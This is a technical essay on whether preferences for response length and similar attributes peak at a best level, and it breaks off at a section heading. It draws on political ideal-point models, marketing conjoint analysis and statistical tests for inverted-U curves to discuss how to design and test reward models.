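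If legislators only compared the bill with the status quo, the far left should be its surest supporters, like the legislator in the spending example who votes yes 99% of the time. A no must mean something else to them. Lei and Rodriguez (2023), in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data*, build this into the spatial model by giving each vote two no positions, one on each side of the yes position. One stands for the status quo and the other for a more extreme policy that some legislators would rather have. With logistic noise, and with $u_Y$, $u_-$ and $u_+$ for the utilities of the three positions,

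$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{u_Y}}{e^{u_-}+e^{u_Y}+e^{u_+}}$$

Suppose that in the spending example, voting no can also mean holding out for \$4 billion. A legislator who wants \$2 billion still votes for the \$2 billion bill 72% of the time, but one who wants \$4 billion votes for it only 2% of the time, down from 99%. Each utility is still quadratic, but the probability of a yes vote now rises and then falls as the legislator's preferred amount increases, because there is an attractive alternative on both sides of the bill. If the extra alternative is moved far enough away, the model becomes the standard one again.

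Duck-Mayr and Montgomery instead use the graded unfolding model from psychometrics, which treats a yes vote as a judgement that the bill is close enough to the legislator's own position. They fitted it to 846 votes by 438 members of the 2019–20 House. It placed the Squad at the liberal end of the chamber, whereas the standard model had placed them among the moderates. For about 17% of the votes, the estimated probability of a yes rose and then fell within the range of members' positions. Across both chambers from 2007 to 2020, that share varied between about a tenth and a third.

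Lei and Rodriguez analyzed every House from 1987 to 2022 and also found the Squad among the most liberal Democrats. On a measure of fit that penalizes complexity, their model scored better than the standard one in every House and better than the graded unfolding model in all but a few. The R package *pumBayes* (2025) can fit their model.

These results show that a monotone model can be badly wrong about a few people even when its overall accuracy is good. In the 2019–20 House, the standard model and the graded unfolding model each classified 96% of individual votes correctly. Both also correctly predicted 81% of Supreme Court decisions held out from fitting. The main evidence that the unfolding models are better is that their rankings match what politicians say and what observers already believed about them. This check is reasonable but loose, because researchers can apply it only to people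 whose views are well known.

Duck-Mayr and Montgomery also tested whether their unfolding model would find opposition from both ends where there was none. They simulated 100 people answering 400 questions under the standard model, and the two models' estimates of people's positions correlated at 0.999. When they added a second, unrelated dimension of disagreement, the unfolding model still recovered the main one. They concede that it could still make this mistake if the second dimension were tied to extremity, for example if party loyalty weakened towards the ends of the scale.

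Another, simpler explanation is that most votes follow the standard model and a few are protests. Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis modeled House votes from 1889 to 2022 this way. They define a protest as a majority-party member's vote against a bill the member would otherwise support, and UChicago News' *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* reports that roughly 1% to 3% of votes are protests. Allowing for them still changes some members' estimated positions considerably, though Fowler and Lewis (2026) expect modest consequences for most research. A protest model and an unfolding model can both correct the Squad's positions, so the correction does not show why extreme members vote no.

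### Length is measured, policy is not

You can't tell from a roll call where the bill and the status quo are. In the spending example, a status quo of \$0 and a bill of \$3 billion, with three times as much noise, would produce exactly the same votes as \$1 billion and \$2 billion, because the midpoint is \$1.5 billion either way. The scale is also arbitrary. Clinton and colleagues suggest fixing it by putting one well-known liberal senator at −1 and one well-known conservative at 1.

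Response length has neither problem, because software can count the words. As with ratings, this leaves far fewer parameters to estimate. For 100 senators and 534 votes, Clinton and colleagues estimate 1,168 parameters, two for each vote and one for each senator. If 100 raters judged 534 pairs of responses that differed only in length, a squared-distance model would need 101, one for each rater and a shared $w$.

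Because lengths are known, a developer can also test the shape of utility directly by showing raters answers of 5,000 and 10,000 words and counting their choices. Carroll and colleagues had to infer both the curve and the positions from the same votes. If raters chose the shorter answer about 50% of the time, that would support a bell-shaped curve, while a rate near 70% or 95% would support a curve that keeps falling. The evidence from legislatures is a reason to run this test, and to distrust squared distance in words until someone has. It can't replace the test, because longer answers take raters more time to read, and a legislator choosing between 998 and 1,000 fighters faces no similar burden.

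Reward learning is closer to ideal-point estimation in politics when software can't count the attribute, as with caution or formality. A language model can rate each response for caution, but the step from 2 to 3 on its scale may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. If the steps are unequal, a midpoint on the scale means little, and an apparent difference between two curves may come from the uneven spacing of the ratings.

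Opposition from both ends shouldn't arise when raters must choose one of two responses and do so by comparing them. It can arise if the form has a button for "both are bad". If the answers are 300 and 600 words long, a rater who wants 50 words and a rater who wants 3,000 may both press it. A model that treats the button as a tie would represent both raters as indifferent between the answers, although one would clearly choose the shorter and the other the longer. Asking for a preference even when both answers are bad keeps that information.

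Raters may also differ in how much they care about length. When Carroll and colleagues let the width of the bell vary between legislators, those at the extremes generally had narrower bells, so they reacted more strongly to differences in policy. With squared distance, however, caring more and choosing more consistently have exactly the same effect on votes. A large $w$ for one rater could therefore reflect either a strong dislike of long answers or more consistent choices, and knowing the lengths does not help distinguish the two.

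## Choosing a form for each attribute

A rubric for chatbot responses may list correctness, length, emoji and the language of the reply. No single curve suits all four, so the designer has to choose a form for each. Market researchers face the same choice with products, whose features include price, sweetness and brand.

### Three models from marketing

Conjoint analysis estimates how much each feature of a product matters to buyers from their judgements of whole products. In a 1978 review, Paul Green and V. Srinivasan distinguished three models. The vector model relates preference to an attribute by a straight line, and the ideal-point model adds a squared term. The part-worth model gives each level of an attribute its own value and joins the values with straight segments, so it can take any shape. A mixed model lets different attributes have different forms.

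More general models need more coefficients. For a study with six response lengths, the vector model needs one, the ideal-point model two and the part-worth model five. With few answers per person, the extra coefficients soon fit noise, which is a reason to use the simplest plausible form. A vector model suits attributes that everyone wants more of, or everyone wants less of, such as price. An ideal-point model suits attributes such as sweetness, where many people want a middle level, and a part-worth model suits attributes with no natural order, such as brand. With plenty of data, part-worths are also useful for length because they show the shape of the preference before anyone picks a formula, but they can't predict preferences beyond the longest length in the study.

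### Sorting a list of attributes

Lists of response attributes need one more category, for attributes that some readers like and others dislike. Four questions, asked in order, are enough to classify most attributes.

1. Can you rank responses by how much of the attribute they have? If not, it is a matter of kind.
2. Could one reader, asking one question, find too little of it in one response and too much in another? If so, it has a best level.
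3. Would some readers always want more of it and others always less? If so, it is a matter of taste.
4. Does everyone want it to go the same way? If so, more is better, or less is.

| Attribute | Form | What to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | More is better | One slope for everyone |
| Length, formality, hedging | Best at some level | A slope and a curvature term |
| Emoji, tables | Liked by some, disliked by others | A slope for each reader or group |
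| Language of the reply | A matter of kind | A value for each option |

The second question specifies one reader and one question because two readers who each have an ideal length can look as if one dislikes length and the other likes it. In a study of answers between 300 and 1,000 words, for example, a reader who wants 100 words will always prefer the shorter answer, and a reader who wants 3,000 will always prefer the longer one.

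An ideal-point model can be unnecessary even when preferences have a peak. People who like emoji would probably still object to forty in one answer, so their preference curve has a peak, but a straight line is adequate if the responses rarely contain more than two or three. An attribute such as whether a response has a table has only two levels, so there can be no peak between them.

Readers can also like an attribute in one task and dislike it in another. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) point out in *HelpSteer* that humor may improve a story but harm formal business writing. In Open Assistant, an earlier dataset that they analyze, humor correlated only weakly with quality (−0.10). Opposite preferences can cancel out, so a correlation that small doesn't show that readers are indifferent to humor.

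The best value of a categorical attribute, such as language, usually depends on the prompt as well. If most of the training data were in English, giving each language a fixed value would reward English replies to Korean questions. The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) avoid this by requiring annotators to penalize replies that are not in the expected language. The designer can then score whether the reply is in the expected language, and a higher score is better.

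### How a benefit and a cost make a peak

Answering the second question relies on intuition. Coombs and Avrunin's argument that good things satiate and bad things escalate gives a reason to expect a peak. Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer (2014), in *From Perception to Preference and on to Inference*, trace this argument to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who studied goals that both attract and repel. Lewin suggested that the attraction and the urge to avoid both grow as a person approaches such a goal, but that the urge to avoid grows faster.

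Coombs and Avrunin give the example of a vacation. Each further day adds less new experience than the last, while missing the comforts of home gets steadily worse. The net value of one more day therefore keeps falling, so once the vacation's total value starts to fall, it can't rise again.

For the question about bread dough, suppose that each 100 words supply half of the useful information still missing, and that all of it together is worth 4 units of utility. The reader takes a minute over 200 words, and the cost of reading is a quarter of the square of the time in minutes. An answer of $L$ words then has utility

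$$u(L) = 4\left(1-2^{-L/100}\right) - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{L}{200}\right)^2$$

| Length in words | Value of information | Cost of reading | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 1.94 |
| 200 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 300 | 3.50 | 0.56 | 2.94 |
| 400 | 3.75 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| 600 | 3.94 | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 6.25 | −2.25 |

Utility is highest at about 290 words. Even if every minute of reading reduced utility by the same amount, utility would still peak where the next word began to add less value than reading it took away.

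The argument doesn't guarantee that the peak lies within the range of interest. Luan and colleagues applied it to a rule for guessing which of two things scores higher on some measure. The rule starts with the best clue and moves on to the next if the two things differ on it by less than a threshold. Raising the threshold means using the best clue less and the others more, so they expected accuracy to peak at some threshold. Across 39 real-world datasets, the best threshold was zero, the lowest possible. Similarly, the best response to a yes-or-no question may be a single word, with every further word making it worse.

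It also fails if the effort of reading stops growing with length. A rater who skims everything after the first 1,000 words spends little effort on the next 2,000. If the answer's length then impresses the rater, utility can rise again.

### Scoring the benefit and the cost separately

If the reward peaks at some length only because longer responses are more informative but take more effort to read, a designer could score informativeness and reading effort separately instead of modeling the peak. The reward would rise with informativeness and fall with reading effort, so the designer wouldn't have to choose a best length. This would describe the reader's reasons more accurately. Unlike a fixed peak, it would also keep working if a language model learned to replace padding with useful material.

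Work in reward learning supports the proposal. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *HelpSteer2* that a reward model trained to predict verbosity as a separate score can distinguish verbosity from overall quality. Zhang and colleagues argue that separate scores make it harder for a language model to raise its reward by improving one quality and neglecting the rest.

A designer who scores the parts separately still has to choose a curve. Suppose informativeness is the number of relevant facts, every 100 words contain four of them, and the penalty is reading time. Both parts then grow in proportion to length, and so does any weighted difference between them, so the reward always favors longer answers or always shorter ones. To make the reward peak at an intermediate length, the designer has to decide how quickly additional facts lose value or how quickly reading becomes tiresome.

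The parts also need to be measured separately, which is hard to do well. In *HelpSteer2*, annotators' scores for correctness and helpfulness correlated at 0.94, so the two scores contain little separate information. The verbosity score doesn't isolate the downside of length either, because the guidelines tell annotators to give a long response a high score whether the length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail".

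Poor attribute measurements can make the combined reward worse than a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model and a separate model of attribute scores, then combined their outputs. The combination did worse than the Bradley-Terry model alone at picking the best of many responses, but better than other methods in reinforcement learning. A second reward model, rather than people, judged both results.

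Readers also differ in how much they mind spending time reading. For a reader who minds it a quarter as much as the reader in the table, the best length rises from about 290 to 435 words. A reward with a single weight on reading time favors the same answer for both readers. An ideal-point model also needs a separate ideal for each reader, but it can estimate those ideals from choices and word counts, without a measure of information.

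Some attributes, such as hedging, are hard to classify as either ideal-point or monotone. The right amount of hedging depends mainly on how likely a claim is to be wrong, and hedging more or less than the evidence warrants misleads the reader. The useful score is the gap between the confidence an answer expresses and the confidence it should express, and a smaller gap is always better.

For length, the two approaches work well together. The designer can include length and squared length in the reward model's regression alongside the available measures of information and redundancy. If those measures capture what readers care about, the coefficient on squared length should shrink towards zero. If it stays clearly negative, readers have a preferred length that the measures don't explain.

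### What annotators' scales measure

Attributes with the same name in two datasets can need different forms, depending on the instructions to annotators. For *HelpSteer*, about 200 US contractors rated 37,120 responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For the first three, 4 is the best rating. The complexity scale runs from language a child could follow to the language of an expert. The verbosity scale runs from "succinct" to "verbose" relative to what the user expects, with "average length" at 2. These two scales record an amount, and their wording doesn't make 4 the best level.

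Wang and colleagues trained a language model to write responses with whatever marks a developer requested, and by default they nevertheless requested 4 on all five attributes. In *HelpSteer2*, they lowered the targets for complexity and verbosity to 2 and kept the other three at 4. They explain that the responses in the new dataset were about three times as long, and that the lower targets gave better results. This is evidence against "more is better" for at least one of the two attributes. It doesn't establish a peak at 2, because they report comparing only 2 for both attributes with 4 for both.

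The correlation between verbosity and helpfulness also fell, from 0.26 in the first dataset to 0.06 in the second. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity had less influence on the annotators. But the correlation could also have fallen because helpfulness peaks at a verbosity mark near 2. The average mark was 1.53 in the first dataset, so most responses would have been on the rising side of the peak. It was 2.00 in the second, so responses would have been on both sides, and the rise and fall would roughly cancel. The datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the responses, so we can't tell from the correlations which explanation is right. Plotting average helpfulness at each verbosity mark would be a better check, and both datasets are public.

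Even when verbosity is marked relative to expectations, the best mark can differ between prompts. One example prompt in the *HelpSteer2* guidelines asks whether a paragraph contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity and 4 for helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content gets 2 for verbosity and 3 for helpfulness. The best verbosity mark for this prompt is therefore 0.

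In the same paper, Wang and colleagues also searched for the weights on the five scores that best predicted the preferred responses in a benchmark. For their 70-billion-parameter model, verbosity got a weight of −0.4 and complexity 0.55. The negative weight could be correcting for a predicted helpfulness score that overrates long answers, rather than reflecting a dislike of them. When they used this reward model to train language models, they left both verbosity and complexity out of the reward. So across two papers, verbosity was treated as something to maximize, keep moderate, minimize and ignore.

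*HelpSteer2* treats caution differently, scoring its benefits and drawbacks separately. Annotators mark each response as safe or unsafe, and a refusal to explain why bread dough rests would pass as safe. An overcautious response loses marks for helpfulness, and also for correctness, where a response that doesn't attempt the task gets 0 under the guidelines. Safety never falls as caution rises, but helpfulness and correctness eventually do, so the sum of the marks can peak at an intermediate level of caution. This peak depends on annotators marking down needless refusals.

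Later releases rely more on written reasons. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a language model checked whether each annotator's reason discussed "the verbosity or succinctness" of the responses. The answer is yes for both "too long" and "too short." For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators made more than 40,000 overall comparisons and wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words for each. A reason can show whether a response had too much or too little of an attribute, but a reward model learns this only if someone turns the text into suitable labels.

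### How wording moves the best level

*RLBFF* (2025) turns the written feedback from HelpSteer3 into principles that a response either fulfills or doesn't. With yes-or-no labels like these, the wording of the principle determines the shape of the reward. The table applies three possible wordings to the answers about bread dough.

| Principle | 50 words | 300 words | 3,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
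| Gives enough detail | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is concise | Yes | Yes | No |
| Has an appropriate length | No | Yes | No |
| One point for each of the first two | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A criterion that asks for "enough" of an attribute sets a minimum, so the reward rises with the attribute and then levels off. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* use similar wording for code, "sufficient comments", which gives annotators no reason to mark down code with too many. "Concise" sets a maximum, and "appropriate" sets both a minimum and a maximum. Because "appropriate" already accounts for the best level, the reward model can treat a higher mark as better. Asking about the minimum and maximum separately produces the same peak and also shows which limit an answer missed.

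When marks record how appropriate an attribute's level is, the model doesn't receive the best level separately, so that level is hard to change later. Wang and colleagues used marks for the amount of verbosity, and raising the requested level lengthened responses from an average of 422 to 1,125 characters. They suggest that executives and engineers might want different settings. A model trained on marks for appropriate length can't be adjusted this way, because its highest setting is the length that the original annotators liked. Serving readers with other preferences requires new marks.

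One solution is to record the level a reader wants alongside the grade. Li, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *PrefDisco*, test whether chatbots can discover and meet the preferences of simulated users. For each relevant attribute $j$, the user has a preferred value $v_j$ and a weight $w_j$, and a language model grades how well response $r$ fits that value. The total is

$$\sum_j w_j\, g_j(r, v_j)$$

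The total increases as any grade increases, but a grade can be highest at a middle level of the attribute. The preferred level can also change with the situation. In one example, a user wants a lot of medical jargon while studying for an exam but little in an emergency.

Li and colleagues describe the preferred value in two ways that imply different forms. In one place they call it a direction, such as high or low jargon, which would let a grader reward ever more jargon for the student. Elsewhere they say the grade measures whether the amount of jargon matches what the user can tolerate, which implies a peak. The difference also affects how to interpret a low grade. It almost certainly means too much jargon if the user wants little, but it could mean too much or too little if the user wants a moderate amount.

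Annotators can avoid this problem by rating both how much jargon each response contains and how well that amount suits the reader. Plotting suitability against the amount of jargon shows which level is best and how that level differs between readers. This doubles the annotators' work for jargon or formality, but software can measure length, so annotators only need to rate how well the length suits the reader.

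## Collecting comparisons that can reveal a peak, and testing for one

Locating a peak requires pairs whose midpoints, halfway between the two lengths, fall on both sides of it. If every midpoint is below a rater's ideal length, the rater will tend to favor the longer response in every pair, as they would if longer were always better. Including a few overlong answers doesn't fix this if the midpoints stay below the ideal. For example, a rater who wants 300 words will choose 350 words over 200 slightly more often than not, because the midpoint, 275, is below 300.

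Long responses also tend to differ from short ones in ways other than length. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), for example, the longer of two outputs was the one meant to be better in 99.3% of comparisons. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding. But nobody had varied the length deliberately, and students with harder problems may have received longer replies.

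An apparent best length can have the same flaw. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge whether a chatbot's answers to 15 reasoning questions were correct. People noticed wrong answers an estimated 54% of the time when the answers were medium-length, 25% when they were short and 31% when they were long. However, each question had only one answer, and the researchers sorted the answers into thirds by length afterwards. Only seven answers across the three groups contained errors, so the errors in the medium-length answers may have been more obvious.

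### A design that varies length on purpose

1. Pick several types of prompt, such as yes-or-no questions, explanations and tutorials, and guess the best length for each.
2. For each prompt, produce at least five versions of one answer, each about twice as long as the last, with content as similar as possible. If the guess is 300 words, use 75, 150, 300, 600 and 1,200.
3. Pair each version with the next one up. The midpoints are 113, 225, 450 and 900 words, two on each side of the guess. On a logarithmic scale they are 106, 212, 424 and 849, so the pairs stay on the same sides.
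4. Randomize which version appears first and which pairs each rater sees.
5. Repeat this across the prompt types and analyze each type separately before combining any. A type with a short ideal and one with a long ideal can cancel out.

These data can reveal a peak without a formula. If raters usually choose the longer answer in the two lower pairs and the shorter answer in the two upper pairs, utility rises and then falls with length. Adding a comparison between a 75-word answer and a 600-word answer helps determine whether to measure length in words or log words, since the two scales predict opposite choices if the ideal is 300 words.

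A fixed set of response pairs works for studying average preferences, but learning one user's ideal from a few answers calls for choosing each pair based on that user's earlier answers.

### How many comparisons it takes

Suppose raters choose the longer answer with probability $p$. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the number of comparisons needed is about

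$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

For $p=60\%$, this gives about 195 comparisons for each group of pairs with similar midpoints. The number falls to 47 for a preference of 70% and rises to about 780 for one of 55%. Comparing versions that are too close in length therefore wastes raters' time. Doubling the length at each step is a reasonable compromise between getting strong preferences and locating the peak precisely.

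Treating each of the four neighboring pairs as its own group takes 780 comparisons per prompt type, or 2,340 for three types. This may be too few, because detecting a peak requires detecting both a rise and a fall. If one group has an 80% chance of showing the rise and another has an 80% chance of showing the fall, the chance of seeing both is 64%. Raising that to 80% takes about 255 comparisons per group, or about 205 with one-sided tests, which are appropriate because the hypothesis predicts the direction of each preference.

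These figures assume independent judgements, but if 13 raters judge the same 15 prompts, something particular to a prompt may sway all 13. With a correlation of 0.1 between judgements of the same prompt, the usual correction multiplies the required number by $1+12\times 0.1=2.2$, from 195 to about 430. More prompts with fewer raters each would be a better use of the same budget.

### What rewriting can hold fixed

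Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, give a mathematical reason to compare versions of one answer. They study panels of language models that score responses. They prove that in a simple model where scores depend on both quality and a surface feature such as length, no number of scores can show which is which, because the two could swap roles without changing the data. If a rewrite changes only the surface feature, quality cancels out of the difference between the two scores. For concise rewrites, they ask a language model to remove redundancy but keep the claims and numbers, and a program then discards pairs that fail its checks.

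Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, use similar rewrites to train reward models. They lengthen responses with filler and repeated sentences, shorten them by pruning, and use a classifier to check that the meaning is preserved. They sort lengths into five bins, from very short to very long, and treat responses in the same bin as equally long. They want a reward model to score content regardless of length, so they treat a preference for the longer of two equivalent responses as bias. The same methods can produce versions for a study of the best length, but people have to choose between those versions.

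*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that rewrites cannot be perfect, and the errors can be systematic. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever change they asked for. Comparing an original with its rewrite therefore mixes the effect of the intended change with the effect of correcting typos. To avoid this, they rewrite each text twice, for example from positive to negative sentiment and back, and compare the two rewrites, since both have had their typos corrected. In a length study, this means using a rewrite for the 300-word version too, even if the original already has 300 words.

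Rewriting twice removes the error only if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and don't interact with the attribute in the reward. That is doubtful for length, since a model that expands an answer is likely to add claims and one that shortens it is likely to drop some. Reber and colleagues also limit their method to attributes with two values, so it would have to be adapted for five lengths.

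Even perfect rewrites would capture only part of the effect of length, because longer text usually says more, and people often want it for that reason. The reader in the benefit-and-cost example likes about 290 words best because extra words add information at first. If all five versions contain the same facts, only the effort of reading varies, and this reader will prefer the shortest. A study should therefore include one set of versions with fixed content, to measure the effect of the extra reading, and another in which the writer adds the most useful material that fits. A peak in the second set is the best length for that writer's answers, and it might fall at a longer length for a writer with more to say.

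### Asking whether a response is too long

Food companies often ask people directly whether a product has too much or too little of an attribute. They use a just-about-right scale, which ASTM's *Just-About-Right (JAR) Scales* (2009) defines as measuring an attribute relative to the level a person considers ideal. For length, the options could run from "much too short" through "just about right" to "much too long". Unlike an ordinary rating, this shows whether a rater who dislikes the length finds it too short or too long. The length at which as many raters say "too short" as "too long" is a simple estimate of the typical ideal.

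Penalty analysis then checks whether people with these complaints like the product less overall. The penalty for "too little" is the average overall liking among people who answered "just about right" minus the average among those who answered "too little". The penalty for "too much" is calculated the same way. In an example from a 2014 presentation to the Society of Sensory Professionals, 292 people rated a product's saltiness and their overall liking on a nine-point scale.

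| Answer on saltiness | Share of people | Average liking | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little | 16% | 7.17 | 0.74 |
| Just about right | 76% | 7.91 | |
| Too much | 8% | 7.41 | 0.50 |

*From By‐Products to Flavored Oils* treats an attribute as a critical problem if more than 20% of people make the same complaint about it (too much or too little) and the penalty exceeds one point. Saltiness meets neither condition here.

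The level that people call just right may not be the one they like best. Popper and Kroll's *Goldilocks would approve* describes an experiment with five lemonades in which the best sugar level was 9.5% on the just-about-right scale but 10.5% by ratings of liking. A separate group tasted both and preferred the sweeter one. *Maximizing overall liking results in a superior product to minimizing deviations* (2015) found the same for coffee-flavored milk, where complaints from 388 people pointed to a stronger, less sweet drink than the one people preferred in a direct comparison. It concludes that consumers "sincerely believe" they want dark, rich coffee when they do not. Raters may likewise believe they want concise answers and call a 400-word answer too long, yet still choose it over a 200-word one.

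People also make the same complaint about some attributes at any level. Popper and Kroll expect people to say a cookie has too few chocolate chips even when they would like it less with more. "Too much hedging" could be a similar complaint, because hedging sounds like a fault. Using just-about-right scales can also change overall ratings. People who filled them in for dairy desserts gave different overall ratings from people who rated only their liking. Scales for the intensity of an attribute did not have this effect.

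The presentation to the Society of Sensory Professionals adds that a penalty is only a correlation. People may call a drink not sweet enough when the problem is too much acid, and they may call an answer too long when it is badly organized. An average near "just right" can also hide both people who want more and people who want less. For one cheese soup, 26% wanted more spiciness (a penalty of 0.59) and 12% wanted less (a penalty of 1.46), so changing the recipe for either group could alienate the other.

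For response length, the scale works best as a cheap first step that suggests which lengths to compare. It is safer to use different raters for the scale and the comparisons, and to test the best length according to the scale against the best length according to the comparisons.

### Why a significant squared term is not enough

The usual test for a peak is to fit an ideal-point model by logistic regression and check whether the curvature term is negative and significant. But the term can also be negative and significant when utility rises steeply and then levels off without peaking.

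Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, found this problem in a study of 188 workers who rated how much they used AI and whose supervisors rated their creativity. The study reported, based on a significant squared term, that creativity peaked at moderate AI use. But 38% of the workers rated their use between 1 and 2 on the seven-point scale, and fewer than 10% rated it between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply among the low users, and a quadratic curve that fits a steep rise followed by a flatter stretch has to come down eventually. When Simonsohn left out the lowest users, the decline among the highest users disappeared, although their data had not changed.

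The same thing can happen with comparisons of length. Suppose simulated raters' utility rises with each doubling of length up to 300 words, and they are indifferent to length beyond that. They make 200 choices for each pair in the design, and each result is set to its expected value to remove sampling error. The last column shows the predictions of a logistic regression on log length and its square.

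| Pair, in words | Longer answer chosen | Fitted by the ideal-point model |
|---|---|---|
| 75 and 150 | 80% | 75% |
| 150 and 300 | 60% | 66% |
| 300 and 600 | 50% | 55% |
| 600 and 1,200 | 50% | 45% |

The curvature term is more than six standard errors from zero, and the estimated peak is at about 600 words, well within the data, even though no length in the simulation is too long. The true log-odds for the longer answer are 1.39, 0.41, 0 and 0. Because the pairs are evenly spaced, the log-odds in the model must fall by the same amount from each pair to the next, so the line that best fits the early drop ends below zero. More data would increase the statistical significance of this false peak.

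### Testing for a rise and a fall

Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, propose a stricter test. If utility is $\beta_1x+\beta_2x^2$, its slope at length $x$ is $\beta_1+2\beta_2x$. For the shortest and longest lengths in the data, $x_l$ and $x_h$, a peak requires

$$\beta_1+2\beta_2x_l>0 \quad\text{and}\quad \beta_1+2\beta_2x_h<0$$

The test supports a peak at the 5% level only if the upward slope at the low end and the downward slope at the high end both pass a one-sided test at that level. In Lind and Mehlum's example, which relates inequality to average income in 29 countries, the squared term has a t-value of 2.89. The downward slope at the highest income has a t-value of only 1.85 ($p=0.03$), so the evidence for a peak is much weaker than the squared term suggests.

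The test also works for logistic regression in large samples, and Lind and Mehlum's R package *utest* (2025) covers such models. When the data are comparisons, $x_l$ and $x_h$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses, not the smallest and largest differences in the regression's columns.

The test rejects fitted peaks that are too close to the edge of the data, but it still assumes that the true curve is quadratic. For the simulated raters, whose true curve is not quadratic, the fitted slope at 1,200 words is −0.43 per doubling with a standard error of 0.15, so the test reports a peak with $p=0.002$.

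*Two-lines* (Simonsohn, 2017) drops that assumption. Its test fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values, and reports an inverted U only if the first rises and the second falls, both significantly. The lines don't have to fit the curve well, because each estimates only the average slope over its range. The test must allow a gap between them at the breakpoint, because forcing them to meet can produce false peaks.

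The hard part is choosing the breakpoint. The current version, which *twolines* implements in R, first fits a smooth curve and finds its highest point within the range of the data. It then moves the breakpoint to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one, a step Simonsohn calls "Robin Hood". After a reader found a case with noisier data on one side and about 20% false positives, Simonsohn switched to standard errors that allow for unequal noise. For the AI and creativity data, the two-lines test gives $p=0.81$.

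For comparisons, a simple equivalent is to estimate one slope from pairs in which both answers are at or below a breakpoint and another from pairs in which both are at or above it. It is best to set the breakpoint before seeing the results, or to choose it with half of the data and test it on the other half. With a breakpoint of 300 words, the simulated raters chose the longer answer in 280 of 400 lower comparisons and 200 of 400 upper ones. This is strong evidence that preference rises with length below the breakpoint, but no evidence that it falls above it. The upper result doesn't prove a plateau, because its 95% interval, 45% to 55%, is also consistent with a mild dislike of longer answers.

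### An interval for the best length

The estimated optimum, $-\beta_1/(2\beta_2)$, is a ratio, so it becomes erratic when the curvature term is near zero. The common delta method approximates its standard error and adds the same margin on each side, which always produces a finite interval. Lind and Mehlum instead use a method that Fieller published in 1943. In this setting, it amounts to testing every candidate length $t$ and keeping those at which the slope could be zero:

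$$(\beta_1+2\beta_2t)^2 \le z^2\left(s_{11}+4t\,s_{12}+4t^2s_{22}\right)$$

Here $s_{11}$ and $s_{22}$ are the squared standard errors of the two coefficients, $s_{12}$ is their covariance, and $z$ is 1.645 for a 90% interval. The data pass Lind and Mehlum's test at the 5% level if and only if this interval lies entirely within the range of the data.

With length in hundreds of words, suppose $\beta_1=0.90$ with a standard error of 0.30, $\beta_2=-0.06$ with a standard error of 0.04, and the two estimates have a correlation of −0.9. The estimated optimum is 750 words, with a 90% interval of about 260 to 1,240 words by the delta method. But the 90% confidence set from Fieller's method includes every length above about 500 words. It also includes lengths below about −3,900 words, which correspond to curves that bend slightly upwards and have no peak. So if there is a best length, it is probably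 above 500 words, but we can't tell from these data whether there is one.

An interval for the best length can mislead if the fitted curve has the wrong shape. Fieller's method gives a best length between about 480 and 815 words even for the simulated raters who never mind extra length. It therefore makes sense to calculate an interval only after a test such as two-lines has found both a rise and a fall.

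### Signs of trouble

- The optimum lies outside the lengths in the study, or its interval reaches the longest one. Longer answers are necessary before anyone can call it a peak.
- The optimum moves a long way when length is logged. For the simulated raters, it is about 600 words with log length and 860 with length in words, so the formula is determining the answer.
- The decline at long lengths disappears when the analyst leaves out the shortest answers, as in the AI and creativity data.
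- The fitted curve falls, but raters don't choose the shorter answer more than half the time in any pair of long answers.
- The peak appears in only one order of presentation, or only when the longer versions are rewrites and the shorter ones are originals.

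## What the evidence on response length shows

Most of the 2026 evidence on response length comes from votes and ratings that people gave for other purposes, so nobody chose the lengths to test for a peak in preference. In the three largest studies, people on average favor longer responses. There is much less data at the lengths where that preference might stop growing or reverse.

### English votes on Arena

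Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analyzed 128,317 votes on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, from mid-2024 and mid-2025. Voters could pick either response, call a tie or reject both. Responses averaged 800 tokens, and the middle 80% were between 81 and 1,700 tokens long.

In their model, utility is linear in the logarithm of length, with a slope that can differ between users and prompts. The average slope is 0.39 per standard deviation of log length, so a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time against a response from the same language model with the same judged accuracy and formatting. If log lengths are normally distributed, the reported range implies that one standard deviation multiplies length by about 3.3, and a response twice as long as its rival wins about 56% of the time.

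The slope has a standard deviation of 0.30 across users, so 9% of users prefer shorter responses on an average prompt. Fradkin and colleagues capture differences between prompts by giving each prompt three scores, chosen to predict how winning responses differ from losing ones. Raising the second score by one standard deviation raises the longer response's chance of winning from 60% to 66%. By the same estimates, lowering it by one standard deviation cuts the average slope to 0.13, and about a third of users would then prefer the shorter response. The typical user is indifferent to length when the second score is one and a half standard deviations below average.

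Some of the apparent variation between users may be variation in the same user's preferences across occasions. Arena links few votes to the same voter, so the model treats every vote as coming from a different person. It therefore can't distinguish one user whose preferred length changes from two users with different, fixed preferences.

### French votes on Compar:IA

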